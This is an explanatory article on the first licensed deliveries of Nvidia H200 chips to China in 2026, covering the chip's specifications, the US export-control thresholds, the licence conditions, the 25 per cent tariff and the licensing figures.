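# Nvidia's H200 chips in China: the first licensed deliveries of August 2026, what led to them and what followed

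## What the H200 is and who must approve a sale to China

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in mainland China. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). These were the first licensed deliveries of the chip to the mainland, eight months after the United States said it would allow such sales. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

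The H200 is an AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs it, released it in 2024 as the most powerful chip in its Hopper generation. Two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, have followed. Hopper also includes the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the US export limits of 2023.

### What the chip does

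A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies these numbers by others that represent the user's text and adds up the results, billions of times over. An accelerator can do many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

The H200's arithmetic speed, measured in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS), depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed but increases rounding error. Memory size determines how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which nearly fills an H200 and leaves no room for working data. At 8 bits, it takes up 70 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read those numbers, and a chip with too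 little of it sits idle between calculations. Links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip and training spreads a single job over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, connects H200s in groups of eight, according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The table sets the H200 beside the H20 and the B200, a Blackwell chip.

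| | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |
| Dense 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Dense 8-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Maximum power | about 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |

The H200 column uses Nvidia's data sheet for the version that goes into eight-chip servers, but gives the chip's dense speeds, which it reaches when it does every multiplication. The sheet lists speeds twice as high, 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. Those apply only with "sparsity", where the chip skips half of the multiplications because the model's designers have set half of the weights to zero. Few buyers can count on sparsity. Lenovo Press, the documentation arm of a company that builds servers around the chip, lists both sets of speeds.

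The H20 figures are less official. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer who asked for a data sheet was told to try the sales team. Most of the H20 column follows *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which found that vendors and third parties agreed. The 8-bit speed is from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that warned against large sales. For the B200, the 16-bit speed is from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, and the 8-bit speed and bandwidth are IFP's figures for an eight-chip server divided by eight. The B200's memory and power figures are Nvidia's launch specifications.

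The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed, but more than four-fifths of its memory bandwidth and the same NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. How much a Chinese company gains by moving from the H20 to the H200 therefore depends on what it uses the chips for.

### Training and inference

To train a language model, a computer has it predict the next fragment of a text, called a token, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H200s, the number that each company reportedly received, could do this in a little over seven days at their peak 16-bit speed. Ten thousand H20s would need 49 days. Real clusters run well below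 peak speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio between the two times would be about the same.

The gap between the H200 and the H20 narrows in inference, which means running the finished model for users. IFP divides inference into two stages. In the first, "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole request at once, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, "decode", the chip generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, an H200 takes about 14.6 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes of weights. The arithmetic for one token (two operations per parameter) takes about 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time in this stage reading memory. An H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the same weights, so for a single user it is only a fifth slower.

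Operators recover some of the idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. By the same simple estimate, which ignores the memory that conversations take up, an H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous users and an H200 at about 200. The H20 is therefore a respectable chip for inference but a poor one for training. The H200 is good at both, so the decision to sell it mattered more than the earlier decisions about the H20.

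Estimates of how far the H200 has fallen behind differ. Nvidia has marketed its GB200 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips, as thirty times better at inference. IFP attributed a factor of 2 to letting Blackwell calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do. It attributed another factor of 3.5 to the links, because the benchmark suited a group of 72 chips and penalised groups of eight. Adjusting for the H200's lower price removed a further factor of 2.5. Together these multiply to about 18, which leaves Blackwell 1.7 times better per dollar.

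The adjustment for links is the least certain of the three. It assumes that a buyer could connect H200s in groups larger than eight, which Hopper hardware once allowed but Nvidia no longer supports. Industry experts told IFP that without larger groups, the H200 costs 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwell for the same output when serving a typical large model at commercial speed. For training, IFP estimated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster. These estimates all date from December 2025 and compare the H200 only with Blackwell. Still, by these estimates, the chip's main drawback is its cost, which a well-funded company can afford.

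### The score in US export rules

The US office that controls chip exports is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It ranks chips by total processing performance, or TPP: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. BIS built its controls around this score in October 2023, when it rewrote the entry for advanced chips on its control list in Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. The dense speeds in the table give the same score by either route:

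- H200 at 16 bits: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H200 at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20 at 16 bits: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H20 at 8 bits: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H200's processing power score is 6.7 times the H20's. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank research note, lists the same scores rounded to 15.8 thousand for the H200 and 2.4 thousand for the H20. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gives the H200 "over six times" the H20's processing power. IFP's summary has "almost 6x", but its own figures for the two chips give a higher ratio.

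In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it possible to license chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 as an example. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, both about a quarter below the limits. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

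TPP leaves out memory, so the H20 could score low and still be useful for inference. IFP points out that TPP can also exaggerate the difference between generations, because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic as interchangeable once their speeds are multiplied by the number of bits. The B300, Blackwell's flagship, has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 in IFP's server figures, but its faster 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP to 54,000, which is 18,000 more than the B200's. That increase doesn't help a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers.

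### The chain of consent

Selling H200s to mainland China requires permission from both the US and Chinese governments. For US permission, the exporter applies for an export licence from BIS, which decides together with other reviewing agencies. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny these applications. It now reviews them case by case, provided that the exporter meets conditions on volume, security and testing.

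The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, BIS still presumes denial for re-exports and for shipments from other countries. The chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, therefore have to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment before the chips can go on to China.

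The detour also lets the US government collect money from the sales. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that sales could go ahead in exchange for 25 per cent for the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. US Customs and Border Protection collects this share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States. When the administration planned to take 15 per cent of H20 sales in 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) pointed to two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. An import tariff avoids both, at least in form, because it is neither an export tax nor a licence fee.

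A sale then needs import approval from China. The US steps rest on published rules, but most of what outsiders know about the Chinese step comes from unnamed people talking to reporters. They say the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, decides on each purchase. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Beijing's method as "case-by-case", the same phrase BIS uses for its own, but the two reviews are separate. BIS considers American supply and military use, while Beijing is reportedly concerned that its companies will come to depend on US technology and neglect Chinese chips. Neither the NDRC nor the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology replied when Reuters asked about the imports in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*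 (2026).

Chinese customs must then clear the chips before the supplier can deliver them to a data centre on the mainland. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that customs authorities told agents within days of the US decision in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so a buyer can take delivery there before the Chinese approvals are complete.

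Either government can block a sale, even if the other approves it. Washington's presumption of denial kept the H200 out of China despite demand from Chinese companies. China had already effectively blocked the H20 after the United States cleared it for sale in 2025. The United States moved faster than China on the H200. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, and according to the August reports, the US allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each. Beijing had by then let about a tenth of that into the mainland.

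## How Nvidia lost the Chinese market, 2022 to 2025

In the year to January 2025, customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, brought Nvidia $25 billion, almost a fifth of its revenue. By autumn 2025 their share had fallen to about a twentieth, and the company was selling almost no AI chips for Chinese data centres. Nvidia had kept the market for three years by building a slower chip each time the US government tightened its export rules. That stopped working in 2025. The US government restricted the H20 and then relented, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

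### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In late August 2022 the US government notified Nvidia and its rival AMD that they would need export licences to ship certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A general rule followed on 7 October. BIS justified it in the Federal Register by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones.

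The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, in total across both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named TPP. A chip that reaches 300 teraFLOPS in dense 16-bit calculations scores 4,800. BIS reviewed most applications to export covered chips under a presumption of denial.

Nvidia's A100, the main data-centre chip of the generation before Hopper, only just met both thresholds. Its published specifications give 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100, the first Hopper chip, was well above both thresholds. But the rule restricted only chips that met both, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure, and it chose link speed. The A800 had the A100's arithmetic speed with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similarly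 modified H100. The slower links affected only jobs spread over many chips, such as training large models.

BIS closed this route in October 2023, when it stopped counting link speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around that parameter. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now required a licence, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded that threshold.

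The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence even at a TPP of 1,600. Without this threshold, a company could have sold several small chips, each under the TPP limit, that together did the work of one large chip. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it added the threshold to pre-empt such workarounds.

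For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, gives two ways for a chip to fall into this band:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The H20 avoided both. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below 3.2, because Hopper's silicon measures 814 square millimetres. A chip with the same TPP would reach 3.2 only if its silicon measured 740 square millimetres or less. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could also give the H20 links as fast as the H200's, the reverse of the trade-off it had made in the A800.

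The 2023 rule also required a licence from BIS to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having an overseas subsidiary take delivery.

### A drop in sales, then a recovery

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in November 2023 that the company was working on chips that would not trigger the new restrictions, Fortune (2023) reported. The chips would come too late to help that quarter. In February 2024 Kress said China made up a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-centre revenue, down from as much as 25%, according to Fortune (2024). The US government had not given Nvidia a licence for any restricted chip.

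Sales then recovered, and revenue from customers based in China doubled from $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 to $25.0 billion in the following year. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, nevertheless said in February 2025 that the controls had cut the company's China sales in half (Fortune, 2025). His statement makes sense if he meant China's share of Nvidia's sales rather than the dollar amount. That share could fall while sales to China rose, because sales elsewhere were growing much faster.

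### The H20 ban of April 2025

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s because of the boom in cheap models from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, Nellis wrote for Reuters. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

The new requirement applied to the H20 and to any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, Nvidia (2025) told investors that month. It applied regardless of TPP, so Nvidia could not escape it by slowing the arithmetic further. The H20's memory and link bandwidth made it useful for inference, and a chip with slow memory and links as well would have had little to offer. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," Huang said in May, according to The Decoder.

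The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial publication Caixin, instead describes the requirement as important leverage in the tariff dispute between the two countries. The supercomputer argument had some basis, since supercomputers need fast links. But the administration reversed itself within about three months, even though the H20 had not changed. That reversal is easier to explain if the ban was partly about bargaining.

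Nvidia (2025) reported the damage on 28 May, in its results for the quarter to 27 April:

| Effect of the H20 licence requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| H20 sales earlier in the quarter, before the requirement | $4.6 billion |
| H20 sales Nvidia could not deliver that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |
| Expected loss of H20 sales in the following quarter | $8.0 billion |

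The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion Nvidia had warned of in April. It covers the cost of H20s Nvidia had already made and supplies it had committed to buy for more. Nvidia had few other customers for the chip because it had designed it mainly for China. Adding the charge to the lost sales would be misleading, because the lost sales are revenue Nvidia never received. Without the charge, Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, would have been 71.3 per cent instead of 61.0.

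Nvidia recovered a little of the money in the following quarter, when it recorded a $180 million benefit from selling some of its H20 stock outside China, according to Fortune (2025).

### The reversal and the 15 per cent

The administration lifted the ban in July, after Huang visited the White House. In August, it separately announced a plan for Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 per cent of their China chip revenue. Axios' *Nvidia has a China problem* (2025) presents the reversal and Huang's agreement to the plan as a single event. Fortune dated the first licences to July, but Nvidia's quarterly report to the US securities regulator, which is the better source, dated them to August.

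The government never made the 15 per cent share a rule. Kress told investors in late August that it had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the share but had not published a regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. There was still no regulation in November, when Nvidia described the expected share as "15% or more". The company warned that it might be unable to pass the cost on to customers, and might face lawsuits, if a regulation were introduced.

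Nvidia had thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to October, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million at 15 per cent. Sales under the licences came to about $50 million, and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million.

### Objections from Beijing

After Washington granted licences, the main obstacle was in China. The Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said this followed proposals by US lawmakers to require certain features in its chips. It separately warned investors that Washington might require mechanisms to track chips and to slow or disable those used in an unauthorised place or way.

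The proposals to add such a feature to future chips gave Chinese buyers reason to worry, but they were not law and were not evidence that existing chips contained it. Nvidia publicly denied that the H20 or its other processors had built-in vulnerabilities. Its account of the dispute mentions no specific flaw that Chinese officials had found. Nvidia said the questions still discouraged customers from buying.

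On 15 September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China had approved its earlier purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to Nvidia, the regulators objected that it had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. Nvidia had done so to comply with US export controls, which barred it from selling its full-speed chips in China. If the regulators confirm the finding, they could fine the company or restrict its networking business in China.

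The Chinese government raised its security questions and announced its antitrust finding publicly, but the evidence that it pressed buyers directly comes from press reports and Nvidia. In August 2025 Fortune relayed reports from Bloomberg and the Financial Times that Chinese officials had pushed companies to halt purchases. In November Nvidia stated as fact, in a regulatory filing, that the Chinese government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using our data center products", including those designed specifically for China. It said the government had also encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors. Nvidia has an interest in how people see the dispute, but a false claim in a regulatory filing could bring legal trouble.

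Beijing could also restrict Nvidia's chips through technical standards. A Chinese agency had announced a plan endorsing new standards for accelerators in new and renovated data centres, based on how much computing a chip delivers per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 delivers little computing per unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia warned that the government could change or apply the plan in a way that would prevent the company from designing a compliant chip.

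### Where things stood in November 2025

Nvidia announced its results for the quarter to 26 October on 19 November. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said large orders for the H20 had "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion in the ten weeks or so before the April ban. Hopper chips as a whole still brought in about $2 billion. Nvidia forecast revenue of $65 billion for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data-centre computing chips sold to China.

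The table shows how China's share of Nvidia's revenue changed. The annual figures come from *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report, and the quarterly figures come from its November filing.

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
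| Quarter to October 2024 | $8.1 billion | $35.1 billion | 23% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $3.0 billion | $57.0 billion | 5% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

These figures assign revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Nvidia adopted that method in 2025, replacing one based on billing location, and recalculated the earlier periods. The change is one reason the 20 per cent for the year to January 2024 is so much higher than the "mid-single-digit" figure Kress gave in February 2024. Kress's figure also covered only data-centre revenue in the latest quarter.

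The same distinction explains how Nvidia could report $3 billion of Chinese revenue in a quarter and also tell investors that it had "effectively been foreclosed" from China. The foreclosure applied to computing chips for data centres, the part of the market that matters for AI. Nvidia also sells gaming cards, networking equipment and chips for cars. H20 sales were $50 million, so nearly all of the $3 billion must have come from other products.

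Nvidia said it could no longer make a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would accept. Congress was also moving to tighten controls. In October the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill, and Nvidia warned that the act would limit the administration's freedom to change the export rules. When Nvidia reported its results, President Trump and Xi Jinping had already met in South Korea, but the company still expected no revenue from Chinese data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Trump said after the summit that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He announced this in December. The H200 has more than three times the TPP at which the 2023 rule had required a licence.

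## Washington's licences and their conditions, December 2025 to May 2026

President Trump announced the H200 sales on Truth Social on 8 December 2025. Trump (2025) wrote that Nvidia could ship the chip to "approved customers" in China, that President Xi had "responded positively" and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. He also blamed the Biden administration for making American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, but Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of one such product, the H20, before the April 2025 ban.

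The post did not explain how a customer would win approval, how many chips it could buy or what the 25 per cent applied to. The American debate over selling AI chips to China continued after the decision, which Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) described as appearing to settle it. Eleven days later the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, introduced a bill to give Congress a say in such sales.

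The details came in January 2026, when Trump signed a proclamation on the 14th that put a 25 per cent tariff on a few kinds of chip, and BIS published its new policy for reviewing export licences on the 15th.

### What the exporter must certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement and changed only how it judges applications. Chips below its limits of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth get case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies a list of certifications. Without them, BIS still presumes denial. Export control law does not require public comment, and BIS made the change without it. The bureau expected to receive about 100 more applications a year.

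The policy covers the H200, AMD's competing MI325X and weaker chips, but only those already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. In 2022 and 2023 Nvidia responded to each new limit by designing a chip that fell just below it. It cannot do that under this policy, because a new chip made for China would come too late to qualify.

The limit on volume also works against special Chinese versions. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. A version made only for China would have no American shipments, so none could be exported. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could export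 up to 1 million to China and Macau. The limit applies to all Chinese buyers together, and the MI325X has a separate one.

BIS said it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Half of H200 sales is well under half of the computing power that Americans buy, because American customers also buy Blackwell chips, which exceed the limits for case-by-case review.

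The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any US order for advanced chips, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions are hard to meet for newly made H200s, because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on versions of the same manufacturing process. They are easier to meet for chips already in stock.

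Other certifications concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military users or weapons programmes, and no party to the sale may be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The exporter must describe the physical security of the site where the chips will go.

A cloud company can rent out an accelerator without moving it, so BIS also asks about remote users. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. A complete list could be very long for Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large public clouds in China.

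The conditions also bar a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the licence, or without BIS's authorisation. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition seems to stop it from doing the same with a model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone can download published weights. Such a restriction would burden a Chinese developer more than the paperwork would, especially one that has built its reputation on open models.

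BIS can check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. Much of what the exporter must certify, though, is conduct inside Chinese data centres after the chips have left the United States. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists this certification risk alongside the extra compliance work.

The laboratory test checks only the chips' specifications, not who will use them. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and it chooses its own samples from each batch. It confirms that the chip's total processing performance, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared. This would catch a faster chip labelled as an H200.

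This easier treatment does not extend to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. BIS still presumes denial for buyers outside China that have a Chinese parent, so a company that obtained H200s for a site in Beijing could not count on the same review for one in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that such sales need a licence. A spokesperson told Quartz that the requirement had been in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026).

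### How the government collects its 25 per cent

Trump imposed the tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation's annex, in the Federal Register (2026), defines the taxable chips by two narrow ranges:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
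| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the tariff as having the same performance thresholds as the licensing policy, but the two only partly overlap. The licensing policy covers every chip below its upper limits, while the tariff also has lower limits. The H20's performance is far below those lower limits, so the tariff doesn't apply to it.

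The tariff also exempts most chips that stay in the country. An importer pays no tariff on H200s for large US data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry or the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States". BIS requires chips sold to China to pass through the United States first, and without that condition few chips would be imported and then re-exported.

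US customs normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, under a scheme called drawback. The White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, excludes these chips from drawback. Otherwise, the government could have ended up refunding its 25 per cent duty as soon as the chips left for China.

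BIS's testing condition makes it harder for an importer to use a foreign trade zone, where goods can sit in the United States before customs charges duty on them. The lab must do its testing in "the customs territory of the United States", and for tariff purposes the zones generally count as outside it.

Suppose an importer declares an H200 at an illustrative price of $30,000. The 25 per cent duty is $7,500. If the seller adds the duty to the price, the Chinese buyer pays $37,500, of which the government receives 20 per cent. If the seller keeps the price at $30,000 and absorbs the duty, it is left with $22,500 and the government receives 25 per cent of what the buyer pays. ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received 10,000 chips, on which the duty would be $75 million per company at this price.

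A fee on exports would have been simpler, but the Constitution bans export taxes and a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences. With the H200, unlike the H20, the administration had a legal instrument from the start, a tariff, which customs officers could collect as part of their routine work.

The justification given for the tariff is weak. The proclamation's main argument is that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs and depends on foreign suppliers for the rest. Taxing H200s that pass through the country on their way to China does nothing to change that. The proclamation says such imports do not help build the American supply chain, which is true but does not explain how they threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary delivered the report behind the tariff on 22 December, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25 per cent charge.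 A challenger could argue that the arrangement is effectively an export tax, but Nvidia had little reason to challenge it, since it might have lost the licences if it won.

### Who received licences

Reuters, citing three people briefed on the licences, reported on 14 May 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, based on the Reuters report, named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among them. The buyers could order from Nvidia or an approved distributor. Lokmat Times' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* named Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, and Lenovo confirmed to Reuters that it had approval. No buyer had received a chip by then, because Chinese companies had grown cautious after guidance from Beijing.

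Reports of how many chips each company could buy differ. Reuters gave a maximum of 75,000 in May. In August the Financial Times gave a maximum of 100,000, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Multiplying by ten companies gives the ceiling that each report implies, and official records now offer a third figure:

| Basis | Chips |
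|---|---|
| Ten companies at 75,000 each (Reuters, May) | 750,000 |
| Ten companies at 100,000 each (Financial Times, August) | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 |

At the illustrative price of $30,000, a million chips would bring in $30 billion before duty, and the government would collect $7.5 billion. Under the 50 per cent limit, Nvidia could export that many only if it had already shipped at least 2 million H200s to American customers.

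Mast published the records on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren had invoked the same law to demand licensing information from BIS, according to Meeks's office in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*.

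BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba's number equals the Reuters maximum, and Tencent's is twice that, which could mean two licences. On this evidence, 75,000 looks like the better figure for the spring. BIS may have raised the allowance later. It was still issuing licences in July, when Li (2026) wrote in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that exports were expanding to a broader group of licensed buyers.

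Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips in the same six months, so BIS approved about 26 per cent of what they sought. BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may still have been pending and rival suppliers may have applied to serve the same buyer.

The identity of the buyers drew more criticism than the totals. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies. He asked whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

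McGuire's percentage is right for approvals, since the four companies account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, or 31 per cent. But only a small part of the approved chips had reached the mainland. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, also notes that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January policy excludes companies that are on the Entity List or meet BIS's own definition of a military user, but it does not exclude companies simply for being on the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its rule, although the case-by-case review left it free to refuse.

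### The argument over selling at all

The case for selling rests largely on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools and code libraries built for Nvidia hardware. A team that switches to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, has to rewrite and retune much of its code. It also finds faults in Huawei's software, and fixing them makes it easier for the next customer to switch. If Chinese teams can buy H200s, fewer of them will switch, and Huawei will have less revenue to spend on its next chip.

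Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, estimated that China's AI market could be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to Lokmat Times, and told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Those figures explain why Nvidia wanted to sell, but not how much its sales would hold Huawei back.

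Opponents start from how much computing power China can produce itself. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post from the time of the January rule, estimated that China could legally acquire 900,000 H200-class chips, twice its expected output of AI chips in 2026. Introl is not an authority on Chinese chip production, so the comparison with domestic output deserves caution. But its estimate of the volume was close to the 879,868 chips that BIS later approved. If all of those had been H200s, their combined TPP would have equalled that of about 5.9 million H20s.

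*The H200 Paradox* (Crosley, 2026) described the new policy as a thirteenfold increase in permitted computing power. The figure appears to come from dividing the new per-chip TPP limit of 21,000 by 1,600, the lowest score at which the 2023 rule could require a licence. But for a Chinese company that had been buying H20s, each H200 would be 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic, with a much smaller gain in memory bandwidth.

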